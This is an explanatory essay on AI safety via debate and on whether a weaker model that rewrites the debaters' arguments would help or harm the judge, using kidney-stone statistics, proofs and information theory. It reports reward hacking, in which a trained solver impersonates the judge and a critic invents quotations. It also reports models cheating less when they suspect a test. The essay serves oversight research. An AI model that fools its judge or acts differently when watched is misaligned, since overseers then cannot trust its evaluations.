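# When a weaker model rewrites the arguments of stronger AI debaters

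## Why debate arguments might be rewritten, and why by a weaker model

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either debater decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or another model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to get true answers to questions the judge could not settle alone.

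One suggested change to debate adds a model, the rewriter, between the debaters and the judge. The rewriter restates every argument in the same neutral style so that the judge responds to what a debater claims, not how forcefully they claim it. The rewriter would usually be weaker than the debaters, for reasons of trust, and a weak model may spoil an argument it does not understand.

### The debate protocol

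In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

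Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater brings up a fact the judge had overlooked. They follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without having to list everything that bears on the choice.

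The method rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater does best by defending a true answer, because a capable opponent will find the flaw in a false one. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Irving and colleagues also offer an argument from complexity theory for why a weak judge might be enough. They model the judge as a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer only the problems in the class P. If one strong model supplies evidence x, the judge can settle statements of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, though perhaps hard to find. Adding an opponent who may answer with any y extends this to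 ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play by both debaters, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number x. The judge can't test every number, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Besides that test, the judge only does some addition and subtraction, and never sees the whole calculation.

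Experiments with real models have given debate qualified support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win raised a model judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports better verdicts in three of five pairings of debater and judge.

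### Why wording is a problem

A debater wins by convincing the judge, and the protocol doesn't require it to do so through the quality of its argument. Some experimenters explicitly ask for rhetoric. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs its debaters to use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, and tells them that winning is the primary objective.

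Model judges respond to such wording even in mathematics, where it should have no effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took problems from six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive statement. One statement claimed that about 93% of people agreed with the solution, another that a mathematics expert had validated it, and another that the judge had approved of this kind of reasoning before. Every judge was susceptible. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores rose the most, by 8%, while GPT-4o, the most robust judge, gave scores up to 4.2% higher. Larger size offered little protection. On one benchmark, the appeal to past judgments raised the scores given by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.1% and those given by a 14-billion-parameter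 Qwen model by 3.4%.

These effects are modest, the judges are old models, and appeals to pity often lowered the score. But a debate judge compares two sides, so even a small effect can decide the result when they are close. Hwang and colleagues found that the bias persisted when judges compared two solutions side by side.

Layout has a similar influence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and similar formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average, so the models' preference is hard to attribute to readability.

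Researchers added all of this wording by hand, but training can lead a model to find such tricks itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting the judge's mistakes to earn reward without doing the task better.) In one condition, the model wrote solutions with no opponent and soon began to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Against a further weakened judge, it wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Its reward kept rising while its accuracy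 fell.

In the debate condition, a second debater criticised each solution before the judge ruled. The solver did not take up the impersonation, its accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher, and it stayed near that peak as training continued. This is good evidence for debate, at least in mathematics. However, the critic developed its own tricks. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed by inventing quotations, accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and writing in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a turn to reply improved the judge's verdicts, but the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations.

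Kenton and colleagues used word limits to keep the contest balanced. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they want restraints that limit expression less. A rewriter is one candidate, though they did not test one.

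### The proposed remedy

It would be simpler to try instructing the judge or the debaters first. The rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) state that the judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. But when Hwang and colleagues warned their judges about persuasion, the warnings removed only part of the effect. Asking the debaters to restrain themselves looks no more promising, because the critic in the Google experiment was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and training for reward overrode those instructions.

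Rewriting prevents the judge from seeing the debaters' original wording. Each debater writes its argument as it likes, and the rewriter restates it in a fixed, neutral house style that is the same for both sides. If the scheme works, a debater gains nothing from capitals, flattery or a confident tone, and training should stop rewarding them.

No published debate experiment appears to have used a rewriter in this way. The closest test comes from consumer finance. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found that models deciding what remedy a complainant should get were slightly more generous when complaints were in the style of better-educated and better-off writers. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote 18,000 versions of 500 complaints into one plain, polite, chronological style. In GPT-4o-mini's own decisions, the gap by education shrank by 94% and the gap by social class by 87%, and the decisions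 remained almost exactly as sensitive to real changes in the facts.

That is encouraging, with some reservations. The gaps in how often complainants received money were small to begin with, at most half a percentage point. The same rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another decision model, and it did not make decisions on individual complaints more stable. Instructions to preserve every fact did not always work. Two outside models audited the study's rewrites, and one found material changes of fact in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. The rewriting model can also easily understand a complaint about a bank charge, so Priest's result gives little guidance about arguments that the rewriter cannot follow.

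*Beyond the Surface* (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence. Model judges tend to favour their own answers, but they did so less when a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both competitors' answers in the same style. For one small Llama model, the measure of bias fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. The styles were "attractive" and "humorous", so the benefit may come more from giving both sides the same style than from neutrality.

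Even a perfect rewriter would leave some of the critic's tricks in place, because a faithful restatement has to keep the content, including any invented quotations. It can remove bold type, which is plainly style. A claim that an expert has checked the solution is harder to classify, because it may be empty rhetoric or evidence. A rewriter has to make many such decisions, and making them well requires understanding what each sentence contributes to the argument.

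### Why the rewriter tends to be weaker

The rewriter should be a trusted model, one that its overseers have good grounds to believe is not working against them, even if a stronger model is available. This is because the rewriter controls everything the judge reads. A rewriter with aims of its own could strengthen one side and weaken the other, and the judge, who doesn't see the original arguments, would be unable to tell.

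Those grounds are easier to find for weak models, which may lack the ability to carry out a deception that survives testing. Overseers can't count on that with a stronger model, so they have to rely on how it behaves in tests and on what they can observe of its work. Both kinds of evidence have become harder to interpret. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),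 a Chinese news account of the findings.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line, down from 34% without it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's own audit also suggests that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. That awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether it made the model behave better or worse.

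A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in ordinary use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, improving its results when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was false. So a model's suspicion that it is being tested is poor evidence that it is hiding something. Choosing a rewriter is still difficult, because a good test score is an uncertain guide to what the model will do afterwards.

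Overseers who want a trusted model are thus likely to settle for an older or smaller one. Better ways of inspecting strong models could let overseers trust one of them to do the rewriting, which would remove much of the problem.

### Three levels of ability

In debate with a rewriter, the debaters are the most capable participants. The rewriter is weaker, and the difference between its ability and theirs on the subject being debated is the capability gap. The judge is also weaker than the debaters, but may be stronger or weaker than the rewriter. For example, a judge who is a human specialist might have understood an argument that the rewriter spoiled.

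The prime-counting debate suggests that a rewriter can spoil an argument the judge could have checked, even if the judge is no stronger than the rewriter. The judge in that debate has to check only a few sums and one number, and can do so without understanding the strategy that led to them. But the rewriter has to pass on every figure and boundary exactly, including those whose purpose it doesn't understand. If it rounds one count, the check at the end fails, and an honest debater may lose.

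A rewriter garbles an argument when it loses or changes any of the content, for example by dropping a condition or replacing an unfamiliar argument with a familiar one. Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on whether, and how often, the rewriter garbles arguments it cannot follow, and on whether it garbles both sides equally. Equal garbling would make debates less informative, so the judge would be right less often. But if difficult correct arguments suffer more than simple wrong ones, rewriting would favor the debater with the simpler case, which could be worse than the rhetoric it was meant to remove.

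## What happens to an argument the rewriter cannot follow

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether kidney stones are better treated by open surgery (treatment A) or by removal through a small puncture in the kidney (treatment B). The figures come from a British study, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (1986), which counted a treatment as successful if the stones had gone or shrunk to less than 2 mm after three months. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) breaks the results down by stone size.

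| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A succeeds more often than B for both small and large stones, yet B succeeds more often overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains that doctors knew the size of the stones and tended to choose the less invasive B for the milder cases. About 77% of B's patients had small stones, compared with 25% of A's. Stone size also made more difference than the choice of treatment. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* puts the success rate at 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones, a gap of 16 percentage points, while the two treatments differ by only 5 points overall.

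A is therefore the better-supported answer, although a trial that assigned treatments at random would settle the matter more firmly. The debater for A might write:

> A is the better treatment, and my opponent is wrong to judge it by the overall success rates. A succeeded in 81 of 87 patients with small stones, and B in 234 of 270. With large stones, A succeeded in 192 of 263 and B in 55 of 80. A did better in both groups, and looks worse overall only because doctors, who knew the size of the stones before they chose a treatment, gave A most of the large ones, which are harder to clear with either treatment. If both treatments had the same mix of patients, 51% with small stones and 49% with large, A would succeed 83% of the time and B 78%.

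The last step weights the two groups by their shares of all 700 patients. This gives 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3% for A and 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9% for B.

The debater for B has less to explain:

> B succeeded in 289 of 350 patients, or 83%. A succeeded in 273 of 350, or 78%. B is the better treatment.

Both figures are true. The mistake is to draw a conclusion from them when the two treatments had such different patients.

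These numbers are probably in current models' training data, so a real rewriter might handle them correctly. Simpson's paradox is still misleading enough that *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests language models on it, using invented data in which a drug seems to help overall but harms patients in every age group. In this example, the rewriter's training data did not include the paradox, so it represents any model given an argument beyond its ability.

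### What the rewriter has to do

The rewriter has to find the claims in the argument, work out which claims support which, separate content from style, and restate the content in the house style. A model may do all this at once, but each part needs some understanding of the subject.

The figures are easy to find, but the importance of "who knew the size of the stones before they chose" is harder to see, because the clause sits in the middle of a sentence and reads like background. The conclusion does not follow without it. Comparing patients with similar stones is right because the size of the stones was settled before treatment and affected both the doctors' choice and the result. If the table had instead grouped patients by something the treatment changed, such as their blood pressure a week later, the totals might have been the right figures to compare, in which case the same numbers would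 have supported B.

The rewriter also has to follow how the claims fit together. The debater for B offers the totals as evidence, so the debater for A has to explain why A's total is lower even though A had better results in both groups. To do that, the debater needs both the group results and the claim about which patients received which treatment.

Content can be hard to separate from style. The rewriter can cut the remark about the opponent counting the wrong thing. "Whatever the treatment" might look like the same sort of emphasis, but the judge learns from it that large stones lower the success rate of both treatments. Without it, a judge could conclude that A is just bad at treating large stones.

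Even a synonym can introduce an error. "Did better in both groups" refers to success rates. If the rewriter changes the phrase to "had more successes in both groups", the statement becomes false, because B had 234 successes with small stones and A had only 81. A judge who checks will find the error and may blame the debater.

### Four kinds of damage, and copying

A rewriter that has lost the thread may leave out whatever seems beside the point. Here, that might be the doctors' choice and everything the debater builds on it:

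> A succeeded in 81 of 87 patients with small stones and in 192 of 263 with large stones. B succeeded in 234 of 270 and in 55 of 80.

This rewrite omits the argument, so the judge gets accurate figures but no answer to B's totals and no sign that the debater gave one. A judge who knows some statistics could still reconstruct the argument.

That is much harder after flattening, which keeps the conclusion but drops the conditions or steps that support it:

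> Allowing for the size of the stones, A is the better treatment.

The sentence gives the judge nothing to check, so the judge has to weigh a bare assertion against the other side's figures. The damage is easy to miss because the sentence is true and reads like a fair summary.

In substitution, the rewriter replaces an unfamiliar argument with a familiar one that resembles it. The debater for A talks about groups of very different sizes, and a common complaint about such groups is that some of them are too small:

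> Only 80 patients with large stones received B. This sample is too small for a reliable comparison, so B's higher overall success rate may be due to chance.

The debater for B can reply that 350 patients received each treatment, which is a reasonable answer to the new argument but doesn't address the original. A rewriter can also replace just one detail. The adjusted success rates, 83% for A and 78% for B, are the overall rates with the treatments swapped. A rewriter that has just read the overall rates might mistake this for an error and swap the figures back, so that the debater for A now reports that B does better on an equal mix of patients.

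The rewriter can also keep the facts but invent a false link between them:

> A did better in both groups. Doctors, who knew the size of the stones, used A for most of the large ones. This shows they thought A was more effective, so A is the better treatment.

The debater mentioned the doctors' choice as an explanation for A's low total. The rewriter turned it into an appeal to expert opinion, which is weak because the doctors may have had other reasons. Someone who compared the two texts fact by fact might miss the error, because it is in the words "this shows".

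Finally, the rewriter can copy the passage unchanged. This doesn't garble the argument, because all the content survives and a capable judge can still follow it. But the jibe at the opponent survives too, and the judge reads one side in neutral prose and the other in the debater's own voice. Training might also teach debaters to put rhetoric in obscure passages, because those get through unedited.

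Copying only the difficult sentences and rewriting the rest would limit the problem, but the rewriter would have to detect which sentences it has not understood. A model that replaces an argument with a more familiar one may not detect that it misunderstood the original.

### Why the simple argument survives

The same rewriter would have little trouble with the argument for B:

> B succeeded in 83% of patients and A in 78%. B is the better treatment.

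The rewrite has dropped the patient numbers, but this hardly matters, because the comparison is still there and supports the conclusion no better or worse than before. The rewriter also has no more familiar argument to substitute, since most readers would compare the two totals anyway. Even the abstract of the 1986 study gives only the totals for these two treatments, though the study compared costs as well as success rates.

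In this debate, the rewriter therefore damages only the argument for the better answer. A judge who could have followed the original argument for A may reasonably choose B after reading the rewritten ones. But a debater defending a false answer may also need a long and intricate argument, which the rewriter could damage too.

### How people retell what they do not understand

People make similar mistakes when they retell a text. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in serial reproduction, in which one person reads a text and writes it out from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Bartlett reported that stories lost their distinctive features along the way and that arguments shrank to "a bald expression of conventional opinion".

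Bartlett's best-known material was *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party, realises that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise after returning home. Bartlett also asked individuals to retell the story several times, instead of passing it along a chain of people. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes how seal hunting became fishing, canoes became boats, and one character's excuse that he had no arrows often disappeared. When something seemed strange, people either left it out or found an explanation for it. One reader, puzzled by the ghosts, decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the whole story easier to understand. Other changes, including the one from seal hunting to fishing, could happen without the reteller noticing.

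Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports the conclusion that memory always distorts, though textbooks often cite him as having shown this. According to the theory, people transform material that does not fit what they already know, while material that does fit should survive largely unchanged. In Bartlett's results, however, more familiar passages changed as well.

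A later experiment tested the prediction directly by having eighty students, in sixteen chains of five, pass on both *The War of the Ghosts* and a more familiar kind of story, an American urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker. On average, their versions kept 24% of the details of the legend and 21% of those of the ghost story. This difference was statistically significant but small, and the number of broad themes that survived did not differ significantly.

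The instructions mattered more. Participants in half the chains had to imagine telling the story to a friend, and those in the other half had to be as exact as possible, as if giving a statement to the police. The stricter instructions improved the retelling of the legend but not of the ghost story. If the same holds for models, telling a rewriter to preserve every step will help least when it doesn't understand the argument.

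The comparison is limited because these people were writing from memory, whereas a rewriter has the original in front of it and should do far better with names and numbers. Chains also add losses that a single rewriting does not. *Bartlett revisited* found that recall of word lists declined markedly as they passed from person to person but stayed constant when one person recalled them repeatedly. The human evidence is most useful on substitution, because the reader who turned the ghosts into a clan seems to have been trying to make sense of the story rather than misremembering it.

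AI systems can also drift towards the familiar. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports this drift in systems that repeatedly turned pictures into words and words back into pictures. It compares the result to experiments in which people passed a mathematical relationship from one person to the next. Whatever relationship the first person saw, later people tended to produce a simple one, such as a rising straight line. A rewriter restates each argument only once, so any drift should be smaller, but it may well also be towards the familiar.

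### A proof with no familiar counterpart

The kidney-stone argument depends on an idea that any statistics course can supply. Strong models now also produce arguments built on ideas that no course or textbook contains. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do it is very unlikely to exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years.

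Proofs in this field often use a code, a redundant way of writing down a proposed solution so that checking a few places exposes most errors. Researchers know the long code very well, and the short code is a more compact variant of it. Moshkovitz said that the new proof uses neither, but "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction.

Moshkovitz complained that the paper invokes earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't rule this out. A rewriter that had read many papers about the long code might describe the new code as a variant of it. If the rewriter restated the proof in terms of older tools, an opposing debater might be able to cite one of those impossibility results against it, and the judge would reject a correct proof for a flaw the rewriter had introduced.

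When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, it appeared that no human had yet understood this proof. But the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so the judge can accept the result without following the argument. Arguments about medicine or policy rarely come with a version that a computer can check.

A strong enough model may also be able to restate such a proof. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one of the paper's central components was meant to guarantee. Astra put together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. But Astra is one of the most capable models available, which makes it one of the hardest to trust as a rewriter.

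## What theory says about a lossy step between debater and judge

Two mathematical results limit how much a rewriter can help a judge. Both apply to a chain of three variables: the correct answer T, the debaters' arguments M, and the rewriter's restatement R. The arguments carry some information about the correct answer because correct answers tend to be easier to defend. If the rewriter has no information about the question beyond the arguments, its restatement can depend on the correct answer only through them, which is written T → M → R.

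For any such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; M)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A restatement therefore contains at most as much information about the right answer as the original arguments. The amounts are equal when the rewriter discards only material with no bearing on the answer, such as capital letters that honest and dishonest debaters use equally often.

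A judge might lose some mutual information and still decide every debate the same way. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and 1953 deals directly with decisions. Let σ be a table of the probability of each possible set of arguments when one answer is right and when the other is. Let K be a table of the probability that the rewriter turns each original into each restatement. If K is the same whichever answer is right, the restatements have the probabilities σ′ = Kσ, and Blackwell calls σ′ a garbling of σ, meaning a noisy copy.

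*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the theorem as an equivalence: σ′ is a garbling of σ exactly when every Bayesian judge does no worse with σ than with σ′, whatever the judge's prior beliefs and however serious each mistake is. A Bayesian judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then makes the choice with the best expected result. Half of the equivalence is easy to see: having the originals can't be a disadvantage, because a judge who has them could always run the rewriter privately and act on the restatement.

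For example, suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, and the arguments lead an ideal judge to the right one 85% of the time. If the rewriter makes the arguments favor the opposite answer in a random 10% of debates, the judge is right in 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of debates, and the information about the answer falls from 0.39 bits to 0.24.

An ideal judge could gain from a rewriter that added information of its own, for example by correcting a debater's wrong date from memory. But the rewriter's job is to restate the arguments, and it usually has less knowledge of the subject than the debaters.

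Blackwell's theorem also assumes that noise doesn't change what the debaters write. Debaters who know about the noise may write differently, and then even an ideal reader can sometimes do better than without it. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) cites simple sender-receiver games in which players do better over a noisy channel than with perfect communication. According to *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), noise can have this effect by reducing the conflict of interest between sender and receiver, though this mechanism is absent when the sender always wants approval. A debater always wants to win, so these results are a weak reason to hope that garbling will help.

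### Judges who are not ideal

The case for a rewriter depends on the judge's faults. Model judges respond to formatting and empty appeals to authority, so they do not always pick the answer that the evidence favours. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that Blackwell's theorem does not guarantee that more information helps such a decision maker, because richer data can push beliefs towards the region where the decision maker errs. In the other direction, *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that anyone who always prefers more information, and can always find some decision in which the extra information helps, must be a Bayesian.

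A judge swayed by style can therefore gain from a rewriter. Suppose a judge would be right in 85% of debates if they considered only content, but in two out of seven debates they side with the more forceful debater, who is no more likely to be correct. The judge is then right in 5/7 × 0.85 + 2/7 × 0.5 = 75% of debates. A perfect rewriter, which removed the differences in force and kept all the content, would bring the judge back to 85%.

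Rewriting could also help a judge with limited time or computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can work out. Under this definition, computation can create information, which violates the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a similar idea. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but someone who cannot factor it learns them only when a computer writes them out. Likewise, a rewriter could spell out a step for the judge or put the steps in a clearer order. It has to understand the argument to do this, so the benefit shrinks as the capability gap between rewriter and debaters grows, and the garbling probably gets worse too.

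### An illustrative model

The model below gives a rough idea of how accurate a rewriter has to be for the benefit of removing rhetoric to outweigh the damage done by rewriting. All of its numbers are invented.

The correct argument has 10 essential steps and the wrong one has 1. Each step survives rewriting with probability p, independently of the others, and an argument survives only if all its steps do. The correct argument survives with probability p¹⁰ and the wrong one with probability p. If both survive, the judge is right with probability 0.85. That probability is 0.95 if only the correct argument survives and 0.2 if only the wrong one does. If neither survives, the judge guesses and is right half the time.

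With p = 0.95, the correct argument survives with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599.

| What survives | Probability | Judge is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments | 0.599 × 0.95 = 0.569 | 0.85 | 0.483 |
| Only the correct one | 0.599 × 0.05 = 0.030 | 0.95 | 0.028 |
| Only the wrong one | 0.401 × 0.95 = 0.381 | 0.20 | 0.076 |
| Neither | 0.401 × 0.05 = 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The products add up to an accuracy of about 0.60, so when the rewriter gets 19 steps out of 20 right, the judge does only a little better than a coin toss.

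The four cases combine into one formula. If the correct argument survives with probability a and the wrong one with probability b,

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.45a − 0.3b + 0.2ab.

At p = 0.99, a is 0.904 and b is 0.99, which gives 0.79. If the judge would be right 75% of the time without a rewriter, as in the earlier example of the judge swayed by style, the rewriter breaks even near p = 0.983. At that value, the correct argument arrives intact about 84% of the time.

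Priest's rewriter would have met this target on consumer complaints, which are easy to understand, even if every factual change the auditing models found had been fatal.

Some of the assumptions matter a great deal. These are the results of changing them one at a time, with p still at 0.95:

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct argument 10 steps, wrong argument 1 | 0.60 |
| Both arguments 10 steps | 0.66 |
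| Correct argument 3 steps, wrong argument 1 | 0.76 |
| Correct argument 1 step, wrong argument 10 | 0.86 |
| 10 steps against 1, judge repairs half of the lost steps | 0.71 |
| 10 steps against 1, but the 10 survive or fail together | 0.82 |

Making the wrong argument equally fragile helps only slightly. When both arguments would otherwise have survived, losing the correct one lowers the judge's chance of being right from 0.85 to 0.2, while losing the wrong one raises it only to 0.95. Losing an argument would do much less harm if the judge noticed it was missing and became less certain instead of siding with the opponent.

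The assumption that steps fail independently matters even more. A rewriter that understands nine steps of a proof may well understand the tenth. If all ten steps always survive or fail together, the correct argument survives 95% of the time and rewriting is clearly worthwhile. Real errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully linked, but clustered around the one or two ideas unfamiliar to the rewriter. Counting errors per sentence would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often whole arguments survive.

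The result also depends on the 75% accuracy used for unrewritten debates. If rhetoric did less harm and that accuracy were 80%, the rewriter would have to preserve more than 99% of steps to match it.

### If the judge is weaker than the rewriter

One could object that garbling does no harm when the judge is weaker than the rewriter, because the judge couldn't have followed an argument that the rewriter couldn't follow.

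This objection is weaker if judges can check a small part of an argument without understanding the whole, as they may be able to do in cases like the prime-counting debate. Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to a single inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and leave open whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words.

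A rewriter can easily ruin this kind of check. If it changes "left adjoint" to "inverse" from one line to the next, for variety or simplicity, the inference no longer has a valid form, and the judge will reject an inference it would have accepted in the original.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out the output of every gate in a logic circuit that represents a computation. Bob either accepts all of them or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the three values Alice gave for that gate. For a circuit with s gates this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

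Suppose a rewriter handled Alice's million values and got one in 10,000 wrong. If Bob chose a gate without seeing the rewritten version, the chance of an error among the three values the judge reads would be only about 0.03%. But if Bob could read the rewritten version, he could point to one of the hundred or so errors and beat Alice even if her original values were all correct. A low average error rate gives little protection when an opponent chooses which step the judge checks. Letting debaters see the rewritten text would also let an honest debater object to the errors, but only if the rules allow a reply and the objection is itself rewritten accurately.

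Judges can also ask questions, which might recover an argument that the rewriter oversimplified. For example, a judge who reads that A is the better treatment "allowing for the size of the stones" might ask how the debater allowed for it. An argument that the rewriter replaced with a different one is harder to recover, because the replacement looks complete and gives the judge no reason to ask. The debater's answers may also have to pass through the same rewriter.

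The objection also fails when the judge is a specialist in the subject. It is strongest when the judge reads each side once, can't ask questions, and knows less than the rewriter about everything relevant. Even this judge can be misled by the rewrite. A judge who can't understand the original argument may realise they don't know enough to decide, and decline to give a confident verdict. But if the rewriter has replaced that argument with a weak one they can understand, they may confidently choose the other side.

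### How debaters would adapt

Debaters trained with a rewriter would learn which arguments survive rewriting. An honest debater might replace a ten-step argument with a three-step one, which in the model would raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.76, just above the break-even point.

It could also look for arguments that still hold if a step is lost. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers and the debater can cite 66 in support, many of those can be wrong without changing the conclusion, but if the debater can cite only 50, a single mistake overturns it.

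The same goes for garbling. If each citation survives with probability 0.95 and the judge needs to see 50 of them, a debater who starts with 66 is almost certain to have enough left. One who starts with 50 keeps them all with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Careless rewriting should therefore do much less damage to arguments that pile up evidence than to chains of reasoning. But an error that affected every citation in the same way would still defeat an argument that piles up evidence.

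Repeating a step of the argument is less promising. A rewriter that misunderstood the step once will probably misunderstand it again, and one that favors concise prose may cut the repetition.

Adapting to the lossy step helps a debater only if some argument can survive it, and sometimes none may. Barnes and Christiano observe in *Debate update* that experts can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The experts' concepts make their reasoning compact, and their trust in those concepts may come from long experience. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) raises a similar worry in its sketch of a safety case based on debate, that a model may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples and have no compelling deductive argument for them.

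A debater may then have to choose between a short argument that uses an advanced concept and a long one that avoids it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a human can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is quite short. A rewriter makes the choice harder. Suppose it conveys the advanced concept correctly half the time, and the long argument has forty simple steps, each of which it conveys correctly with probability 0.99. The short argument then reaches the judge intact 50% of the time and the long one 67%, both below the roughly 84% needed to break even.

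Training would then start to affect the debaters' answers as well as their arguments. A debater rewarded only for winning gets no reward for a true answer that loses. If the false answer has a simple argument that survives the rewriting, as the comparison of totals did for the kidney stones, training will favour that answer. This would also be hard to detect. An audit of the rewriter at the end of training might find very little garbling, because the debaters would have stopped using the arguments that the rewriter had garbled.

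It would be better for the debaters to admit that they can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. With a rewriter in between, the debater might have to argue that the rewriter can't convey any defence of the true answer, and that argument would also have to pass through the rewriter.

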